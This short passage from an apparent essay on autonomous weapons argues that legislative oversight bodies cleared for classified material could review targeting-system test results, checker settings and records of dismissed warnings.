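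Armies will not publish everything about how they choose targets, so full public review is unrealistic. But *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that democracies already have oversight bodies that receive classified operational material. Such a body could examine the test results, the checker's settings and the record of dismissed warnings. Unless it had to report to such a body, a state could keep all the evidence that international law might require without showing any of it to its legislature.
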